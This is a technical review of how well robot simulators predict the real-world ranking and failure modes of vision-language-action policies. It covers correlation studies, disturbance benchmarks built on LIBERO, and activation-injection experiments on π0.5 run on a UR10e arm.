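On the Google Robot, r was 0.98 for picking up the can, 0.86 for moving objects together, 0.92 for the drawers and 0.97 for the apple task. MMRV ranged from 0 to 0.11. Li and colleagues also tried ranking the policies without a simulator, by how accurately they predicted the actions in 25 recorded demonstrations. For the can task, this method gave an r of 0.46 and an MMRV of 0.41, compared with 0.98 and 0.03 for SIMPLER.

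The high correlations depend heavily on the weakest policies. In the can task, the RT-1 checkpoint from the beginning of training succeeded in 13% of physical trials and Octo-Base in 29%, while the other four policies succeeded in 76% to 92%. Without the two weak policies, r falls from 0.98 to 0.62. SIMPLER also ranked the top three in the wrong order, but their real success rates were within seven points of each other. With 75 trials per policy, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the low MMRV seems reasonable.

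The numbers from the WidowX arm are more fragile. For stacking blocks, r was 1.00, but two of the three policies never succeeded in simulation or on the real arm, and the third succeeded in 3 of 24 physical trials. Any simulator in which only that third policy succeeded would have produced the same correlation.

The physical scores are also incomplete. The operators stopped testing the earliest RT-1 checkpoint on the drawers after two trials because it might have damaged the robot, and the comparison used zero as its real success rate.

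### A second test with newer policies

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) independently tested SIMPLER. The paper mainly describes a robot station that runs, scores and resets physical trials automatically. To check the station, people ran 50 trials by hand for each of six policies on each of five tasks. The team also ran the policies in SIMPLER on four of the tasks, leaving out cloth folding, which SIMPLER's simulator did not support.

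The table gives successes out of 50 for four of the six policies, first on the robot and then in SIMPLER. The other two never succeeded on the robot in these tasks. r and MMRV are calculated from the published counts for all six. Open-π0 is an open reproduction of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. MiniVLA is a smaller VLA, and SuSIE generates an image of a subgoal and then moves towards it.

| Task | OpenVLA | Open-π0 | MiniVLA | SuSIE | r | MMRV |
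|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 40 / 32 | 24 / 34 | 32 / 30 | 2 / 0 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Close drawer | 46 / 2 | 45 / 24 | 49 / 23 | 13 / 41 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Eggplant to basket | 1 / 1 | 7 / 45 | 38 / 10 | 0 / 7 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Eggplant to sink | 0 / 0 | 47 / 6 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Zhou and colleagues cite opening the drawer as a task on which SIMPLER matched reality well (r = 0.94). SIMPLER did separate the three capable policies from the three others, but it ranked Open-π0 first, when it was the worst of the capable policies on the real robot.

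In the sink task, SIMPLER underrated Open-π0, which succeeded in 94% of physical trials but only 12% of simulated ones. The ranking was still correct because every other policy failed every physical trial. In the reverse task, moving the eggplant to the basket, the ranking was wrong. A laboratory relying on SIMPLER would have chosen Open-π0, which succeeded in 14% of physical trials, over MiniVLA, which succeeded in 76%.

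Differences between the simulated and real scenes may explain part of the mismatch. For the eggplant tasks, Zhou and colleagues reused SIMPLER's existing sink, which closely resembled their own but was not modelled on it. However, they built the simulated drawer to match their station, using the exact dimensions and a photograph of the real background, and SIMPLER's ranking of the policies at closing the drawer was still inaccurate.

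The physical scores are noisy too. When Zhou and colleagues had the station test Open-π0 on the drawer task nine times in a row, with 50 trials each, the first seven results varied by no more than about ten points in either direction. Then the success rate dropped, apparently because the motors had overheated after eight hours. Noise of this size could explain why two policies with close scores swap ranks, but not the 62-point gap between MiniVLA and Open-π0 on the basket task.

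### Policies that lose unequally

Let gᵢ = Rᵢ − Sᵢ be the number of points that policy i loses when it moves from the robot to the simulator. If policy A is better than policy B on the robot, the simulator reverses their order when

g_A − g_B > R_A − R_B

On the basket task, MiniVLA scored 56 points lower in simulation than on real hardware, while Open-π0 scored 76 points higher. This reversed their ranking, as MiniVLA led by 62 points on real hardware but trailed by 70 in simulation.

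Some simulator errors affect all policies similarly. Li and colleagues varied the drink can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. Success rates changed by up to about 15%, but the MMRV stayed at 0.031 in every case. Lower friction presumably makes grasping harder for every policy.

Errors in the images tend to affect policies less evenly, because policies rely on different visual details. On the task of moving objects together, Octo-Base succeeded 35% of the time on the real robot but 4% in SIMPLER. The earliest RT-1 checkpoint went from 2% to 5%, so it ranked above Octo-Base in simulation. This swap accounts for the task's entire MMRV of 0.11.

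Making only parts of the simulated images more realistic can make the policy ranking less accurate. In the drawer tasks, the ranking error (MMRV) for three policies was 0.087 with no visual corrections. It rose to 0.142 with a photographed background and a retextured cabinet but the original robot arm. It fell to 0.050 only when Li and colleagues corrected the arm as well. They suspect that policies perform poorly when parts of a scene do not match.

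How a policy was trained can also affect whether simulation ranks it correctly. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for training robots partly on videos of people. The scores of one method, AMPLIFY, which predicts how points in the image will move, fell considerably more than the others' between simulation and the real robot. The simulated demonstrations came from a motion planner and were smooth, while the real ones were less even because people steered the robot by hand. Xiao and colleagues think this difference made AMPLIFY's predictions worse on the real robot. Leaving AMPLIFY out reduced the ranking error (MMRV) from 0.060 to 0.007.

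### Newer simulators

The most direct comparison of simulators is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). The researchers ran five VLAs, three from the π0 family and two from NVIDIA's GR00T series, on nine tasks with DROID hardware. They compared 1,115 physical rollouts with 11,800 simulated ones in the SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM simulators. Every comparison involved a change to the scene, the objects or the instruction.

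REALM did best, with an average r of 0.79 and an MMRV of 0.030. VLA-Arena had 0.73 and 0.060, and SIMPLER only 0.40 and 0.128. SIMPLER was at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues had matched it to two other robots. The difference between REALM and VLA-Arena may not mean much, because each real success rate comes from about 45 rollouts (five for each of nine tasks), so a rate of 50% has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points.

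The same study found that REALM ranked the policies better after a little fine-tuning on demonstrations from the simulator. The average r rose from 0.79 to 0.88, and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Some policies became worse at some tasks, but the fine-tuning seems to have removed part of the disadvantage of never having been trained on simulated images. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the rankings were still reasonable, but the simulator was less accurate about which changes hurt the policies than it had been without fine-tuning.

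This remedy has two drawbacks. First, the simulator scores a modified copy of each policy. Second, the researchers could tell that ten demonstrations were better than twenty only because they had physical results for the same five policies, so a laboratory without such results would not know how many demonstrations to use.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, improved the simulator instead. Their system reconstructs a scene from a single video, including object shapes, how drawers and doors move, and estimates of mass and friction. They compared five policies on four easier tasks and three policies on three harder ones. For the harder tasks, they fine-tuned each policy on 50 real demonstrations per task, but no policy in the comparison had trained on data from the simulator. The average r was 0.91 and the average MMRV was 0.018. Every published physical-robot success rate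 in this comparison is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per policy and task, or about 725 in all.

Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in PolaRiS, a 2025 system that also reconstructs real scenes. The average r was only about 0.31. On one task r was −0.40, and on another it could not be calculated because no policy succeeded in the simulator. But PolaRiS works better when policies are first fine-tuned briefly on its simulated data, a step Ranawaka and colleagues deliberately skipped. Their result shows that PolaRiS depends on this fine-tuning, but it does not show that PolaRiS ranks policies badly when used as intended.

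Three policies are also very few for a correlation. They can be ranked in only six ways, so random scores would rank them correctly one time in six, compared with one in 120 for five policies. The four easier SimFoundry tasks are therefore better evidence than the three harder ones, but the average weights every task equally.

H2RBench used the PolaRiS pipeline with a different reconstruction method, and Xiao and colleagues adjusted friction for some objects. For each combination of method and task, they trained one policy on simulated robot demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another on real demonstrations and tested it on a real robot. No trained policy ran in both settings, so the comparison is between training methods. Across 16 combinations of method and task, the correlation between simulated and real scores was r = 0.89.

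Pooling tasks in this way can inflate r. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of real trials on an easy task, and in 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator that scores them 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one ranks them wrongly on both. But r across the four points is 0.96, because both policies score much higher on the easy task in simulation, as they do in real trials. MMRV avoids this problem here because Xiao and colleagues calculated it separately for each task. It was 0 for placing a mug on a plate and 0.17 for stacking bowls.

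The table puts these tests side by side.

| Simulator | Policies compared | Physical trials | r | MMRV | Tuning for the target setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, Google Robot | 6 | 27 to 75 per policy and task, with one test cut short | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.00 to 0.11 | Simulator only |
| SIMPLER, *AutoEval* tasks | 6 | 50 per policy and task | 0.13 to 0.94 | 0.00 to 0.46 | Simulator, for the drawer scene |
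| REALM | 5 | About 45 per policy and type of change | 0.79, or 0.88 after fine-tuning | 0.030, or 0.015 after fine-tuning | Policies, on a few simulated demonstrations |
| SimFoundry | 5 on four tasks, 3 on three | Probably 25 per policy and task | 0.91 | 0.018 | Simulator; on three tasks also the policies, on real demonstrations |
| PolaRiS, without its fine-tuning step | Same as SimFoundry | Same as SimFoundry | 0.31 | 0.23 | Simulator; policies as for SimFoundry |
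| H2RBench | 4 training methods | 16 combinations of method and task | 0.89 | 0.060 | Simulator; separate policies for each setting |

### Choosing a policy and predicting its failures

A high correlation between simulated and real scores is a good reason to use a simulator to choose between policies similar to those originally tested. Policies are similar in this sense if their scores drop by about the same amount in the simulator, even if some perform better than others. Two checkpoints from one training run probably qualify. Among its three RT-1 checkpoints, SIMPLER misordered only one pair on one task, and the scores of that pair differed by less than seven points on the real robot.

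The old correlation is much weaker evidence when a policy has a new design. Li and colleagues did not test OpenVLA, Open-π0 or MiniVLA, and the original correlations gave no sign that SIMPLER would misjudge them. Whether SIMPLER ranks policies correctly therefore depends on which policies it is ranking. Before trusting a simulator with a new kind of policy, a laboratory would do well to run that policy and a familiar one on the robot. Fifty trials of each are enough to expose an error like the one on the basket task. Such trials also take less human labor than they used to. The station built by Zhou and colleagues ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed a person only three times.

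A high correlation is not enough to predict how often a particular policy will fail on the robot. In SimFoundry, which had the highest average correlation of the newer simulators, π0 stacked dishes successfully in 34% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones. The MMRV for that task was still 0 because the simulator ranked the policies in the right order. On other tasks, policies with simulated success rates between 32% and 40% had real success rates between 40% and 68%. So a policy that succeeded in about a third of simulated trials could fail on the robot most of the time or never.

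Simulators can overestimate or underestimate how often a policy fails. Most of the policies in SimFoundry did better on the robot than in simulation, but Open-π0 failed in 10% of SIMPLER's basket trials and 86% of the real ones. Estimating a policy's real failure rate therefore requires physical trials of that policy, although simulated trials can reduce the number needed.

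## Do the disturbances that break a policy in simulation break it on a robot?

A simulator that ranks policies correctly can still be wrong about what makes each one fail. To test this, researchers keep the policy fixed and disturb one thing at a time, such as an object's position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. In two October 2025 benchmarks that did this with LIBERO tasks, but without a physical robot, policies with success rates above 90% often collapsed.

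### Collapse in LIBERO

The standard LIBERO test closely resembles the training data, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds, and only slightly different object positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects' appearance and size, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions, the task itself and the surroundings. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 rollouts per task. When the starting positions changed, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 did best, but succeeded in only 38% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal.

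How far the objects have to move is less clear. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once objects moved more than 0.2 units, and for π0.5 at roughly 0.4. *LIBERO-PRO* does not define the unit, but LIBERO's physics engine normally works in metres, so 0.2 units may be 20 cm, which is a large displacement for a bowl on a table.

The policies often seemed to repeat a memorised movement. When a can of soup replaced the bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction, the arm picked up the soup. When the bottle was missing, the gripper closed on air where it usually stood. (Activation injection can help to find the internal cause.)

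*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of disturbance. Success rates fell most when the arm's starting pose or the camera's position changed. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6% with a new starting pose and to 15.8% with a new camera position. OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 37.2% and 59.7% under the same two changes. New lighting lowered the two models' rates by only 15 and 11 points, partly because the wrist camera's close-up view changes little with the lighting. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts when the main camera's image was black.

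π0's score fell by only 24 points when the layout of objects changed, far less than in *LIBERO-PRO*. Fei and colleagues' layout changes included added distractors, which had little effect on several models, and moved targets, which lowered those models' scores much more. The size of a drop therefore depends heavily on how a benchmark defines the disturbance, even within one simulator.

A policy can also seem more robust than it is. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 16 points, but on LIBERO-Object it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

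Newer models are much less brittle. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a policy that scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. The policy succeeded 96.2% of the time when the starting pose changed, a disturbance that had made π0 fail almost every time. The simulator therefore did not make the collapse in the 2025 tests unavoidable.

### Lighting, textures and a gift-wrapped arm

SIMPLER, by Li and colleagues, is an early comparison of simulation with hardware. It tested two versions of RT-1, one of which was trained with augmentation (randomly altered copies of its images). The table shows how much each disturbance changed the success rate, in percentage points, averaged over two tasks in simulation. The robot figures come from an earlier physical study, so the disturbances were similar but not identical.

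| Disturbance | Simulator, no augmentation | Robot, no augmentation | Simulator, augmentation | Robot, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera angle | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

The simulator ranked all five disturbances correctly by severity for the version without augmentation. For the version with augmentation, it swapped only lighting and distractors. It also predicted the camera angle's effect to within two points. The largest error was for table texture, whose simulated effect on the version without augmentation was 25 points too small.

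The simulated figures don't show whether each change raised or lowered success. The underlying success rates show that changing the lighting sometimes helped. Without augmentation, RT-1 moved one object near another in 47% of simulated rollouts under normal lighting, 48% in darker light and 60% in brighter light. A small lighting effect both in simulation and on the robot could therefore be a gain in one and a loss in the other.

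Li and colleagues also used the simulator to predict the result of a physical test before running it. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's own arm, while RT-1-X was less so. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate at picking up a can fell from 29.3% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. As predicted, Octo-Base lost a larger share of its successes. The losses were similar in percentage points (29 and 24), but Octo-Base's could not have been larger because its success rate fell to zero.

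### Physical copies of simulated disturbances

In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) built physical versions of four simulated tasks. They 3D-printed the objects in different colours, textures and sizes, swapped table mats and wallpaper, moved the camera and shone coloured light on the scene. They trained one copy of PerAct, a policy that works from a 3D reconstruction of the scene, on simulated demonstrations and another on physical ones. They then tested each copy in the setting it was trained in, with three runs of ten rollouts under each disturbance.

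With no disturbance, the simulated and real success rates differed by 6.67 percentage points. The difference was below five points for several disturbances, including coloured light, distractors and table texture. Across all disturbances, R², the share of the variation in one set of results that a straight-line fit to the other explains, was 0.614. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven disturbances, including distractors and coloured light, but only about 0.5 for object colour, table texture and camera angle.

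These values are weaker evidence than they seem. Each data point was one run of one task, so R² partly measures whether tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard on the robot. If a disturbance lowered scores by 10 points on every simulated task and by 40 on every real one, R² could still be 1.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, each fine-tuned on real-robot data from DROID, both in simulation and on hardware. It compared nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real rollouts on seven tasks. Scores included partial progress, so in a five-stage task, a robot that reached, grasped and lifted an object but got no further scored 0.6.

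They tested five disturbances on real hardware, all of which changed the scene's appearance or the movement required. For each one, the simulated and real scores correlated strongly and were mostly close to equal. If the scores are close both with and without a disturbance, the disturbance must lower them by roughly the same amount in simulation and on the robot, although this check could miss small differences.

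The severity ranking of all 15 disturbances in REALM comes only from simulation. Unseen objects had the largest effect, followed by moved objects and distractors, while lighting and image blur had the smallest. A new camera angle sometimes improved the scores.

### Which disturbances hurt most

In the physical trials for *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, the five policies faced four kinds of disturbance. The researchers compared their severity with

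I = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_d is a policy's success rate under disturbance d, and S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest rates under any of the disturbances. The mildest disturbance scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The table shows averages over the five policies.

| Setting | Visual changes | Wording | Layout | Unseen object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
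| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

Only REALM reproduced the disturbances' order of severity on the robot. The researchers had first changed REALM's layout test because they found that the original version mostly altered the distractors and left the target object in place. In VLA-Arena, the worst disturbance for every policy was a changed layout, while on the robot the worst was always an unseen object.

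The formula doesn't preserve how much the success rate drops. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time under its mildest disturbance and 55% under its worst gets the same two scores, 0 and 1, as a policy that falls from 60% to 10%. The scores also don't measure how a policy performs without disturbances.

The next table summarises how well the simulated effects matched the physical ones.

| Disturbance | Direction | Order of severity | Size of the effect |
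|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | Matched | Matched for RT-1 | Within 2 points for RT-1 |
| Table texture | Matched | Matched for RT-1 | 2 points off for one version of RT-1, 25 for the other |
| Lighting | Unclear | Mild in both settings for RT-1 | Within 4 points for RT-1, ignoring direction |
| Distractors | Unclear | Mild in both settings for RT-1 | Within about 3 points for RT-1, ignoring direction |
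| Object colour | Matched for PerAct | Among the worst in both settings | Uncertain |
| Moved object | Worse than visual changes in both settings | Matched in REALM, too severe in VLA-Arena | Not reported separately |
| Wording | Worse than visual changes on the robot and in REALM only | Matched in REALM only | Not reported |
| Unseen object | Worse than visual changes in both settings | Matched in REALM, too mild in VLA-Arena | Not reported separately |
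| Arm's starting pose | No physical comparison | No physical comparison | No physical comparison |

### Do visual disturbances carry over better?

One plausible explanation is that simulators predict the effects of visual disturbances better than those of contact and dynamics disturbances. A renderer can reproduce a new camera angle almost exactly, while simulated friction is only an approximation. The accurate camera result in SIMPLER fits this.

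In the *Practical Recipe* study, the correlation between five policies' simulated and real scores varied by benchmark and type of disturbance. REALM's scores correlated less well with the real ones under visual changes (r = 0.67) than under layout changes (0.87) or with unseen objects (0.88). VLA-Arena had a larger gap, with 0.24 for visual changes and 0.86 for layout. SIMPLER showed the opposite pattern, with 0.70 for visual changes and 0.42 for layout. With so few policies and physical rollouts, chance could explain some of these differences.

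Layout changes and unseen objects do not isolate the effects of contact physics. Moving a bowl mainly tests whether the arm goes to the right place. An unseen object changes the grasp, but it also looks different, and each simulator used its own set of unseen objects. VLA-Arena may have underestimated their effect because its objects were easier.

A direct test would change friction, mass or control delay by the same amount in simulation and on a robot. Li and colleagues varied mass and friction only in simulation. Pumacay and colleagues included both in their simulator but don't describe varying either on a robot. None of these studies changed friction or control delay on a robot, so there is too little evidence to decide whether visual disturbances carry over better than physical ones.

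### Narrow training data or the simulator?

The brittleness in the LIBERO results may come from narrow training data rather than the simulator. The policies trained on demonstrations in which each object stayed in nearly the same place. A network can imitate those demonstrations by learning to reach for a fixed spot, and it could learn the same habit from equally repetitive demonstrations on a real arm.

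Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations. In the same simulator, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

Policies trained on narrow physical data are brittle too. PerAct learned its physical tasks from five demonstrations each, and changing the colour of the object it handled cut its success rate on the real arm by 82.6%. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that π0.5, when fine-tuned only on physical demonstrations, also did much worse on a real arm if the objects or starting poses were unseen. Adding varied simulated demonstrations made it more robust.

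Sedlacek and colleagues tested π0 in REALM after it had trained on the varied DROID data, and moving the object lowered its average progress score by only 0.12. In *LIBERO-PRO*, moving objects reduced π0's success rate to zero. This difference also suggests that varied training data helps a policy tolerate moved objects, but the two tests used different displacements and scores, so training data may not explain all of it.

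Narrow fine-tuning does not always produce a collapse. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated the model ABot-M0, which scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training for the disturbances. The model's design and earlier training evidently matter as well.

Varied experience in a simulator can also make a policy robust on hardware. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) refined policies written as computer code, using only the LIBERO simulator. Adding an adversary to the refinement raised the policies' success rate on a real Franka arm from 0% to 85% under two disturbances. But it also raised success without disturbances from 40% to 100%, so part of the gain came from a generally better policy.

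To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the training data and the test setting independently. A laboratory could fine-tune two copies of the same VLA on 50 physical demonstrations each, keeping the object in the same place for one copy and varying its position across the table for the other. It would then test both copies on the real arm and in a matched simulator, first with the object in a familiar place and then with it moved. *RoboSnap* (2026) uses a suitable physical disturbance, a shift of about 10 cm in a fixed direction.

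If the narrowly trained copy fails in both settings and the other copy in neither, the training data cause the failure. If both copies fail in the simulator but work on the arm, the simulator causes it. If the narrowly trained copy fails in both settings but does worse in the simulator, the data and the simulator both contribute. Training on physical demonstrations matters because a policy trained only in simulation might fail on the arm before anyone moves the object, and then there would be no drop in performance to measure.

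With 50 rollouts per condition, the physical half would take 200 rollouts, enough to detect a collapse like the one in *LIBERO-PRO*. None of the studies above made this full comparison. The LIBERO results are good evidence that narrowly trained policies can be brittle, but they do not show how often a policy with broader training would fail on a robot when an object moves.

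## Replaying recorded activations on a physical arm

In LIBERO, a policy often reaches for an object's old position after the object has moved. To look for the cause, Grant and colleagues used activation injection, which overwrites a policy's activations during one task with those recorded during another. They published simulated results in March 2026 and later added trials on a UR10e, an industrial arm. They think the policies have learned "motor programs" bound to coordinates, each of which moves the gripper to a fixed place whether or not the object is there.

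### Overwriting the last two layers

The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. In the main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded the output of layers 16 and 17 during task A, then injected it while the policy ran in task B's scene with B's instruction. They compared the arm's movement with ordinary rollouts of A and B.

Across 1,968 injected rollouts in simulation, π0.5 completed task B only 2.6% of the time. It usually moved towards where task A's object would have been. Overwriting the vision-language part instead tended to make the arm stall until time ran out. Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert encodes the movement and the vision-language part encodes the goal, but they have tested this division only in simulation.

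### Whose movement does the arm follow?

To compare two rollouts, Grant and colleagues take the cosine between their actions. It is 1 if the actions point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. For each injected rollout they calculate

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

The rollout follows A if Δ is above 0.05 and B if Δ is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie. The override rate is

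override = (rollouts that follow A) / (rollouts that follow A or B)

This formula leaves out ties, so a model can have a high override rate even if many of its rollouts resemble A and B about equally. Grant and colleagues also published the share of all rollouts in which Δ is positive. The table includes two smaller VLAs, X-VLA and SmolVLA.

| Model | Override rate | Rate over all rollouts | Ties |
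|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 20.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% in LIBERO, 54.2% on the simulated WidowX | 52.8% | 32.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | None, because its scoring has no tie band |

Only the π0.5 result is clearly robust, and ties make no difference to it. Ties account for most of the gap for OpenVLA-OFT. They cannot explain the gap for GR00T, because leaving out 5.6% of the rollouts would barely change a rate of 6.7%. The two GR00T rates must come from different scoring methods or different sets of rollouts. X-VLA's rate over all rollouts also depends on the scoring method, and is 52.8% when the comparison uses the gripper's velocity and 39.5% when it uses the action vectors.

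A rate near 50% is also weak evidence that a policy is following A. Grant and colleagues injected random directions of the same size into π0.5, and the arm counted as following A, by the sign of Δ, in 50% of 50 rollouts and 45.5% of another 200. Its average cosine with both tasks was close to zero, so it was following neither. SmolVLA's 52.1% and X-VLA's 54.2% could therefore come from arms that the injection merely threw off course.

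The override rate is also a coarse measure. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of A's recorded steps, π0.5 still counted as following A in 87% of 54 rollouts. For three copies fine-tuned on different amounts of data, the figure was 70% to 83%. A shuffled recording is no longer a coherent movement, so a high override rate shows that the arm moved roughly in A's direction, not that it carried out task A.

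### The trials on the UR10e

For the physical trials, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, using 335 demonstrations that totaled a little over an hour of recorded movement. Without intervention, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 trials (76.2%), with success rates between 66.7% and 86.7% on individual tasks.

They then chose one pair of tasks and injected each task's activations while instructing the arm to do the other, again at layers 16 and 17. In the control trials they injected nothing or a random direction of the same size. People classified each trial as the injected task, the instructed task or neither. The table shows how many trials followed the injected task.

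| Condition | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the second direction, the arm had to pick up a soft toy. It reached for the toy in every trial, but in eight it failed to grasp the toy and then did something else. The injection therefore worked in all 52 trials if scored by the first reach, and in 44 if scored by the whole rollout. The simulated measure is based on the direction of movement, which is closer to scoring the first reach. The 99.6% result in simulation is therefore not comparable to the 44 of 52 on the arm.

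In a second experiment, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper without grasping the object. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Moving an object by about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

### Why the arm went to the recorded position

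The injected policy's blindness to the moved object follows largely from the method. As a formula, π0.5's ten-step correction of random noise ε is

action = ε + δ(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀)

Here δ is the step size and each v is an output of the action expert. Layer 17 is the expert's last layer, so overwriting all of its output fixes every v at the value it had during task A. Only the noise can still differ:

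injected action = A's action + (ε_B − ε_A)

On the arm, this leftover noise weakened the override and made the gripper commands too large. Grant and colleagues therefore reused the noise from the recording, which makes the last term zero. They checked in simulation that the injected network then outputs exactly A's action. With fresh noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, compared with an action size of 1.03.

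With the noise matched, the network sends the arm the same commands as in task A, whatever the cameras show. Replaying a saved list of those commands should have the same effect. Moving an object does not change the commands, so an arm that follows them accurately will close its gripper at the object's old position.

The trials show that the intervention works on real hardware, which was not certain in advance. The arm repeated a recorded movement accurately enough to finish a task, and the random directions show that the content of the injected activations matters, not just their size. But the trials are poor evidence about how π0.5 determines where to reach, because the injection removed that step. This also explains why the override rate stayed at 54 out of 54 when, in simulation, Grant and colleagues cut the fine-tuning data to a tenth.

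A weaker injection leaves the camera images some influence. In another simulated experiment, Grant and colleagues mixed the recorded and live activations:

h = (1 − α) h_live + α h_A

With α = 0.25, 4 of 35 rollouts followed A and 19 completed B. With α = 0.5, 34 followed A and 3 completed B. Half of the signal still came from the live scene at α = 0.5, so that result is more informative about the policy than complete replacement. However, it covers only seven pairs of simulated tasks, and the physical trials all used α = 1.

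### The same policies without injection

The UR10e trials give some evidence against the claim that matters to robot users, that policies replay coordinates in normal operation. When Grant and colleagues moved the object, gave the policy the instruction for task A and injected no activations, the arm went to the object's new position. They accept that the replay of coordinates was a property of the injected program.

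The simulated evidence for the claim doesn't depend on injection. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting arrangements in one consecutive block, but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring blocks. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed from every arrangement in the first block, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23 of them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more directly in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by swapping the requested object with another one in LIBERO and noting where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always closed it where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 rollouts.

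They also moved objects by different distances and left the old position empty, which is closer to what Grant and colleagues did on the robot. π0.5 reached objects moved less than 20 cm in every rollout, those moved 20 to 30 cm in 55% of rollouts, and those moved farther in 24%. π0 reached objects moved less than 20 cm in 42.5% of rollouts and never reached those moved farther.

The physical result therefore doesn't contradict the simulated one, because 10 to 15 cm is within the range of displacements at which the simulated π0.5 also always reached the object. To find out whether the physical policy behaves like the simulated one at larger displacements, a laboratory would have to move the object more than 30 cm without injecting activations, and ideally put another object in its old place.

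Zhang and colleagues also found that an arm can return to the old position for two different reasons. They kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model moved the arm where the scene's original task would have taken it, so the scene determined the movement. The π-family models mostly moved it to where the newly named object had been in training, so for them the instruction selected a memorized location.

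This second result conflicts with one from Grant and colleagues, who swapped object names in the instruction and found no significant change in where π0.5's gripper ended up. They measured the gripper's final position rather than its first grasp, and the two studies may have used different checkpoints, so it isn't clear which finding is more general.

### Instructions that the network encodes but doesn't follow

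In an early workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues reported that π0.5 succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the right one. Yet a linear probe on the model's activations classified which kind of instruction it had received with 99.3% accuracy. They concluded that the network reads the instruction but does not use it.

Later experiments support a narrower version of this. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues independently ran three models without instructions. The table lists their success rates alongside Grant and colleagues' newer results for π0.5, which come from 500 rollouts per suite.

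| Model, no instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fang and colleagues) | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 (Fang and colleagues) | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0.5 (Grant and colleagues) | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5.8% | |
| π0 (Fang and colleagues) | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

With instructions, nearly all of these rates are above 85%. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so the scene doesn't show which task to perform, and every model does badly without instructions. In the other suites, the scene usually identifies the task, and OpenVLA-OFT performs almost as well without instructions. π0.5 performs much worse without them even in those suites, so it does use its instructions.

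A model that ignores its instruction can still succeed if the instruction matches the task it learned for that scene. Fang and colleagues therefore gave the models new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. On average, π0.5 carried out the new task in 13.2% of rollouts and the scene's original task in 60.9%, compared with 0.4% and 78.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Removing the original task's object from one set of scenes raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the familiar object had been drawing the arm away from those tasks.

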